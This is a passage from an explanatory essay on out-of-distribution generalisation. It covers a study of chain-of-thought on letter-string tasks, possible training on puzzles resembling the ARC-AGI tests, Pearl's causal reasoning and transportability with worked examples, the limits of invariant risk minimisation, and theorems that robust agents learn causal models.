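The most direct experimental challenge to this optimism came before these results, in August 2025, when Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University published *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* Chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Nobody outside the large laboratories knows exactly what data commercial models were trained on, so the Arizona State team trained its own models from scratch on data it controlled completely.

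The tasks are operations on short strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. Another moves the last letter to the front, so ABCD becomes DABC. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write down the intermediate string. The researchers then tested the models on combinations of operations, string lengths, numbers of steps and question formats that were missing from the training data.

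The models were practically always right on familiar combinations of operations, but almost none of their solutions to new combinations were completely correct, even when each operation had appeared in training as part of other combinations. Some solutions reached the correct final string through the wrong steps. Replacing letters and moving them round gives the same result in either order, so a model could write the steps in the order it had learned and still get the right answer. A small amount of further training on a new combination restored accuracy, but the team regarded this as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases, not as real generalisation.

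The design is clean because the researchers knew precisely what was new to the models. Its weakness is the models' size, since the main ones had four layers and represented each piece of text with 32 numbers, whereas the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has 12 layers and uses 768. The software engineer Sean Goedecke replied that such small models may lack abilities that appear only in large ones. Goedecke also objected that each string problem has one fixed procedure, so solving it involves no choice between options and little occasion to correct a mistake by trying something else. Those two activities are much of what reasoning models do.

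The training method matters at least as much as size. The models learned to imitate worked solutions. They were not rewarded for correct answers and could not test a result when they met a new combination. The study is good evidence that imitating chains of reasoning is a form of data fitting and can fail in the same way as other fits, but it does not test a system that receives feedback on the new task. The models recovered quickly after a few new examples, which is consistent with the results of the puzzle-solving systems, whose accuracy comes partly from training on such examples. Still, the failure on recombined operations is a reason for caution wherever a model reasons at length and nobody checks the result.

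### Did the laboratories train on similar puzzles?

High scores would mean less if the models had trained on near-copies of the tests. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a laboratory could produce such copies without obtaining the hidden puzzles. A model generates new puzzles of the same type, solves them and keeps the solutions that pass an automatic check, which the laboratory then uses for training. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover the likely test puzzles so densely that a model needs little adaptation to solve them.

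The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning text by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly took 3 to be green and 6 to be magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the digit code that the puzzle files use for colours. Chollet said in 2024 that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Competition teams do such things openly. The 2025 winners trained their model on 3.26 million samples made from synthetic puzzles and altered copies.

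Scores on the two newer tests can differ widely, which fits this explanation. In ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on the still puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7%. On the games, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can learn the rules of a game. Practice on similar puzzles could explain the gap between the two tests, but so could weaker memory over long tasks or a difference in harness.

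For the games themselves, the question is open. Keeping the test games hidden guards against memorisation, and their different mechanics make the 25 public games less useful as practice, but neither precaution rules out training on thousands of generated games. Astra's improvement over Sol was also narrower than it looked. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index of abilities from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor, and that it got worse at some tasks, including scientific programming. These results would be expected if OpenAI had trained for games in particular, but equally if better memory and planning help far more with games than with the other tasks in the index.

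If a laboratory trained a model on generated games, the model would still have to discover each hidden game's rule by playing, but discovering rules in grid games would be a familiar task. The training distribution would then be a distribution over games, and the usual held-out guarantee would apply with games as the examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average score on 55 independently drawn games lies within about 18 percentage points of the true average with 95% probability. That true average covers only games of the kind that ARC Prize's designers make, so the inequality gives no guarantee for other kinds of unfamiliar task, however high the score.

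Practice on similar problems explains the mathematical proofs less well. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture could not have been in the training data, and its central construction was new to a specialist who had spent years on the problem. Laboratories do train their systems on a lot of mathematics, but mathematicians also learn from earlier proofs. ARC Prize is developing a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will focus on tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

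## Would a model of causes generalise where a fit does not?

An agent figuring out an unfamiliar game predicts what each action will do and then checks the prediction. Judea Pearl has long argued that such predictions require a model of causes, and that data alone do not provide one. If Pearl is right, a causal model might keep working in conditions where a model fitted to data fails.

### Pearl's three arguments

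In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) says that data fitting comes from a faith that the secret to rational decisions lies in the data. Data interpreting uses data to learn about the processes that generated them, and combines the data with people's models of those processes. Pearl argues for interpreting on three grounds.

One reason to start from a model of causes is that it saves time. Learning from data alone resembles evolution, which is slow because most mutations are useless or harmful. When COVID-19 broke out, the data were sparse and from unreliable sources, so anyone who had to act quickly relied on existing models of how epidemics spread. Existing theories also help people decide which data to collect and which experiments to run.

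Pearl's argument from transparency is that a machine has to store its knowledge in some form, and the form determines which questions it can answer. Correlations alone, for instance, do not show what would happen if somebody changed a policy. The argument from explainability is that the people who use the results judge policies and assign blame in terms of cause and effect, so machine learning researchers need to know that language whatever methods they use.

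Transparency matters most for generalisation because a change of policy is also a distribution shift. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Association questions concern what one observation suggests about another, written $P(y\mid x)$. Intervention questions concern what will happen if somebody sets $X$ to $x$, written $P(y\mid do(x))$. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Pearl holds that no amount of passive observation can answer intervention questions.

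Two lights on a machine are enough to show this. Suppose each light is on half of the time, and both are in the same state 80% of the time. Light $X$ may be driving light $Y$, or $Y$ may be driving $X$. In both cases $P(Y=1\mid X=1)=0.8$, but if an engineer forces $X$ on, then

$$P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))=\begin{cases}0.8 & \text{if } X \text{ drives } Y,\\ 0.5 & \text{if } Y \text{ drives } X.\end{cases}$$

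Nobody can distinguish the two machines by watching them run undisturbed, just as no method can distinguish the two target tasks in the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation. A model fitted to the observations predicts 80% for both machines. Someone who knows which light drives the other also knows whether the old relation will still hold under the intervention.

### Can causal knowledge come from data?

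Empiricists answer that interventions produce data too. The blog version of Pearl's paper, *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2020), includes an email exchange with the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Bengio pointed out that babies and chimpanzees learn about causes before, or without, any formal theory. They observe changes that they or others bring about, and these observations are "still data, just of a richer kind". Bengio added that human theories are sometimes wrong or incomplete, so a machine that depends on them has the same flaws.

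Pearl replied that a baby and a chimpanzee exposed to the same stimuli come to understand the world differently because the baby is born with a richer template for organising those stimuli. The mathematics of causal models provides such a template for machines. Bengio agreed, but classed the template as an inductive bias, a built-in preference of the kind every learning method has.

By this point they disagreed mainly about which field should guide the other. Both accepted that a learner needs both data and some prior structure, and Pearl recommends a hybrid of fitting and interpreting in his paper. His three levels also allow for learning from experience, since a child learns the effects of actions by playing. In the two-light example, a learner could find out which light drives the other by forcing $X$ on a few dozen times.

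The barrier therefore applies to passive data, but today's systems are not limited to passive data. In Nvidia's ARC-AGI-3 harness, for example, the program an agent writes for each game is a small model of interventions. Even the text used to train language models contains many reports of experiments. Pearl wrote in 2018 that no learning machine in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered. That is no longer true. He also predicted in *Data versus Science* (2020) that data fitting would dominate only temporarily, but the leading systems of 2026 still get most of their knowledge from large-scale training.

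### Carrying an experiment to another city

Often somebody has done the right experiment, but in another place. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when its result carries over, which they call transportability. In their example, doctors want to use the result of a randomised trial from Los Angeles in New York, where people are older on average and nobody has run a trial.

If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the result for New York is

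$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z).$$

Here $P$ refers to Los Angeles, $P^*$ refers to New York, and $z$ is an age group. The trial supplies the first factor, and a census of New York supplies the second.

Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate of young patients by 20 percentage points and that of old patients by 5. If half the people in Los Angeles are young, the average gain there is $0.5\times20+0.5\times5=12.5$ points. If 20% of New Yorkers are young, the gain there is $0.2\times20+0.8\times5=8$ points.

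The arithmetic is the same as for re-weighting in domain adaptation, but the causal theory adds a way to decide whether to re-weight and by which variable. Suppose the trial recorded each patient's language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency has no influence on recovery, but older people tend to be more proficient. In a survey, 72% of New Yorkers are proficient, compared with 60% of people in Los Angeles. New Yorkers may be older, or they may learn the language earlier in life.

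| | Los Angeles | New York, if people are older | New York, if people learn earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are young | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Proficient among the young | 40% | 40% | 64% |
| Proficient among the old | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Proficient overall | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| True average gain, in points | 12.5 | 8 | 12.5 |
| Gain predicted by re-weighting on proficiency | – | 11.75 | 11.75 |

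In the trial, the average gain is 10 points among proficient patients and 16.25 among the others, so re-weighting on proficiency predicts $0.72\times10+0.28\times16.25=11.75$ points for New York. This is wrong whether people there are more proficient because they learn the language earlier or because they are older. In the first case, the original figure of 12.5 carries over unchanged. In the second, the doctors need data on age. They cannot work out which case applies from the survey of proficiency.

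A different formula applies when the treatment changes the recorded variable, as a drug may change cholesterol. Pearl and Bareinboim show that if the cities differ only in how cholesterol responds to the drug, the correct weight for each cholesterol level is its share among New Yorkers who take the drug, $P^*(z\mid x)$.

To keep such cases apart, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a selection diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a square marker points to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. In the original example, the marker points to age. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its mechanism is the same in both populations. The finding carries over if a set of algebraic rules called the do-calculus can turn the desired quantity into an expression with only two kinds of term: experimental results that the marked differences do not affect, and quantities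 observable in the new population without an experiment. For the overall effect of a treatment, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

### Looking for causes by fitting several domains

A causal model requires someone to draw a diagram of what causes what, which nobody can do for the pixels in a photograph because pixels do not cause one another. Invariant risk minimisation is an attempt to find stable relations without a diagram, by comparing several training domains.

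Arjovsky and colleagues explain the idea with a chain of three variables, which could be rainfall $X_1$, the level of a river $Y$ and the reading of a gauge $X_2$:

$$Y=X_1+\text{noise of variance }\sigma^2,\qquad X_2=Y+\text{noise of variance }1.$$

The best prediction of the level from both inputs is

$$\hat Y=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2.$$

If $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one domain and 20 in another, the best weight on the gauge is 10/11 in the first and 20/21 in the second. The best prediction from rainfall alone, $\hat Y=X_1$, is the same in both. If the gauge later breaks and shows a million, only the prediction from rainfall is still useful. But while the gauge works, predicting from rainfall alone has a mean squared error of 10 in the first domain and 20 in the second, compared with less than 1 in either domain when using both inputs.

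The method looks for features $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that solve

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

The constraint requires the same classifier to be the best possible for these features in every domain. The features may change in frequency between domains, but their relation to the label has to stay the same. The invariant representations of domain adaptation, by contrast, only make the features equally frequent across domains.

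Solving the problem exactly is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R^e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

Now $\Phi$ returns the prediction itself, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies it. The penalty is positive if scaling all predictions slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some domain. On the coloured digits, this version reached a test accuracy of 66.9%, far above plain training, though its designers chose the settings using results from the test domain.

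### When the search for invariance fails

The penalty is weaker than the constraint it replaces. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath and colleagues) shows the consequences with a version of the digits reduced to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape gives the wrong label 10% of the time in every domain, while colour does so 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the test domain. The table gives the loss, which is half the mean squared error.

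| Method | First training domain | Second training domain | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Penalty (very large $\lambda$) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The exact method ignores colour and has the same loss in every domain. The practical method relies on colour even more than plain training and does worse in the test. All three trained predictors still assign the same labels, so the damage here is to confidence. Adding more domains of the same kind does not help, because some predictors that use colour have zero penalty in every possible domain of this family. The method picks one of these predictors as long as colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each training domain. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on such images, however, training with the penalty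 worked about as well as plain training.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many training domains the exact method needs. In their model, some hidden features have the same relation to the label everywhere, while $d_e$ others have a relation that varies between domains. The inputs are a mixture of both. If the mixture and the learned features are linear, the method finds the best invariant predictor only when the number of training domains $E$ satisfies

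$$E>d_e.$$

The reason is a matter of counting equations. For a feature that follows a bell curve around a different average for each label, the best weight is proportional to its average divided by its variance. A combination of the varying features, with weights $p$, therefore appears invariant if

$$p^\top\mu_e=c\,\sigma_e^2\quad\text{for every training domain } e,$$

where $\mu_e$ holds the features' averages for one label in domain $e$, $\sigma_e^2$ is their variance there and $c$ is a constant. This gives $E$ equations for $d_e$ unknown weights. With no more equations than unknowns, there is generally a solution, and using it lowers the training error, so the method prefers it. A problem with 100 varying features would need 101 domains. The three training styles available in a PACS test would be enough for two.

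Arjovsky and colleagues had derived a larger number of domains for the linear case, $d-r+d/r$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of independent directions that the learned features keep. For 100 inputs and 10 directions, the formula gives 100 domains. They observed that two are often enough in practice, which is consistent with the coloured digits, where only colour varies.

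With non-linear features, having many training domains is no longer enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training domains and behaves like a plainly trained predictor everywhere else. It incurs almost no penalty and matches the ideal predictor on nearly all the training data. Far enough from the training domains, however, it gives nearly the same answers as plain training, and it is almost always wrong if the varying features have reversed their relation to the label. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but does not show that gradient descent would find it. Still, the objective rules it out only if the training domains roughly cover the possible ones, in which case plain training should also do well.

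Kamath and colleagues similarly conclude that generalisation depends on how the unseen domains relate to the training ones. If domains vary continuously with some setting, even infinitely many training domains may fail to reveal which relations hold in the rest. If they vary analytically, so that their behaviour over any short range of the setting determines it everywhere, almost any two training domains are enough for the exact method. An engineer cannot tell from the training domains whether the unseen ones follow the same pattern.

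These results explain why the method gained so little in DomainBed's comparisons. Stable relations may still be useful, since the exact method succeeded whenever its conditions held.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

One can also start from success and ask what it implies. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision, such as a diagnosis. Its regret $\delta$ is the gap between the best possible average payoff and its own:

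$$\delta=\mathbb E^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb E^{\pi}[U],$$

where $U$ is the payoff, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $\pi^*$ the best one. A shift is an intervention on the environment. It is local if it changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all the others, for example by forcing a light on or reversing its state.

The theorem says that if the regret is at most $\delta$ under every such shift, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The probabilities $P'$ in this model satisfy

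$$|P'(v\mid pa)-P(v\mid pa)|\le\gamma(\delta),$$

where $v$ is the value of a variable and $pa$ are the values of its direct causes. The error limit $\gamma$ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The main assumptions are these:

- The decision affects the payoff but not the environment. A diagnosis qualifies, while a move in a game does not.
- The best decision depends on the domain, so that there is something to adapt to.
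- The agent does well under all local interventions on all the relevant variables, including hidden ones, and under random mixtures of them. It knows which shift has occurred and does not retrain.
- The environment is not one of the rare, finely balanced ones in which a variable never affects the average payoff.

The two lights illustrate how the proof works. Suppose the agent bets on whether $Y$ is on and earns 1 if it is right. An experimenter announces that with probability $q$ they will force $X$ on, and that otherwise they will force $Y$ off. Writing $a$ for $P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))$, the chance that $Y$ is on is $qa$. A perfect agent switches its bet from "off" to "on" when this passes one half, at

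$$q^*=\frac{1}{2a}.$$

If $X$ drives $Y$, then $a=0.8$ and the agent switches its bet at $q=0.625$. If $Y$ drives $X$, then $a=0.5$ and betting on "on" is never better. The experimenter can therefore learn the direction of cause and effect from the bets alone. An agent with a regret of up to 0.02 might switch anywhere between 0.6125 and 0.6375, which would put the estimate of $a$ between 0.784 and 0.816.

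Richens and Everitt compare such an agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a new treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, a doctor or a medical AI must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

This supports Pearl's side of the argument, because an agent that has learned only correlations cannot adapt to all these shifts. It also means that no training method can guarantee low regret under interventions on both $X$ and $Y$ if the training data cannot show whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$.

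But the theorem holds however the agent was trained, which supports the empiricists. If fitting data from enough domains produces an agent that succeeds broadly enough, that agent has learned a causal model without anyone having to draw a diagram. Richens and Everitt add that training on many domains rewards learning such a model, though this does not guarantee that training will succeed. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret for any payoff that depends on the same variables.

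A critic might object that the theorem nearly assumes its conclusion, since an agent that responds well to every intervention can obviously answer questions about interventions. Richens and Everitt reply that the agent makes only one decision, yet its choices reveal the relations among all the variables upstream of the payoff, even hidden ones. In practice, nobody can test a real system under every intervention, but they expect that success on fewer shifts still implies some causal knowledge, though less of it. Good prediction without interventions does not imply any causal knowledge, which is why a network can predict planetary orbits almost perfectly without having learned the law of gravitation.

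### Later work on causal agents

The assumption that an agent's decisions don't affect its environment excludes robots and game players. Ceriscioli and Mohan dropped this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). They proved that agents whose actions change their environment must also have learned the causal model if they can adapt to distribution shifts, and gave an algorithm for extracting that knowledge from the agent's behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and others, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continue this line of research.

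*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) deals with an agent that does not know which shift has occurred. The agent starts with a causal model and treats each possible shift as an intervention on it. It keeps a joint probability distribution over the current state and domain, which it updates as it observes more. The value of a plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on, so those methods still apply.

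An agent that can learn causes from data may still benefit from being given the correct causal graph. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models of simulated multi-agent environments. When the models could observe everything and had the same data, one without a causal graph predicted unfamiliar conditions as well as one with the correct graph. The graph helped when observations were incomplete and when the layout of the environment changed. This fits Pearl's argument from expediency, since prior knowledge was most useful where the data were poorest.

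A causal model can also need less data to adapt after a shift. Suppose that $X$ causes $Y$, that each has ten possible values, and that only the frequencies of $X$ change. A model that stores $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ has to relearn nine numbers, while one that stores $P(Y)$ and $P(X\mid Y)$ may have to relearn all 99. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) confirms that the causal model adapts faster by a large factor when the intervention is on the cause.

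### Where a causal model fails too

A causal model's conclusions depend on assumptions that data cannot always test. Pearl acknowledges that when a diagram has an arrow between every pair of variables, no observation can confirm or refute it, so the answer rests entirely on the assumptions. Selection diagrams also require knowledge of which mechanisms two populations share. If every mechanism may differ, every variable gets a marker and nothing learned in one population carries over to the other.

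The formula for New York also needs trial results for every age group that lives there. If the trial included nobody over 80, the term for that group is missing, and the diagram does not supply it. The analyst has to assume that the effect on people over 80 resembles the effect on people in their seventies, or that it follows some known law.

The causal model also fails when the mechanism itself changes. If a common diet in New York blocked the drug in young patients, their gain would be zero and the true average gain would be $0.8\times5=4$ points, but the formula would still predict 8. Invariant risk minimisation has the same limit. Arjovsky and colleagues exclude shifts that change how the label depends on its causes, because prediction would be impossible if such changes were arbitrary.

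The causal approach has one advantage here. If the doctors suspect that the drug works differently in New York, they can add a marker that points to recovery. The rules then show that the trial result does not carry over, so the doctors know they need a new trial. A plain fit would return a number without any warning. But if nobody suspects the diet, nobody adds the marker, and the causal model also gives a wrong answer without warning.
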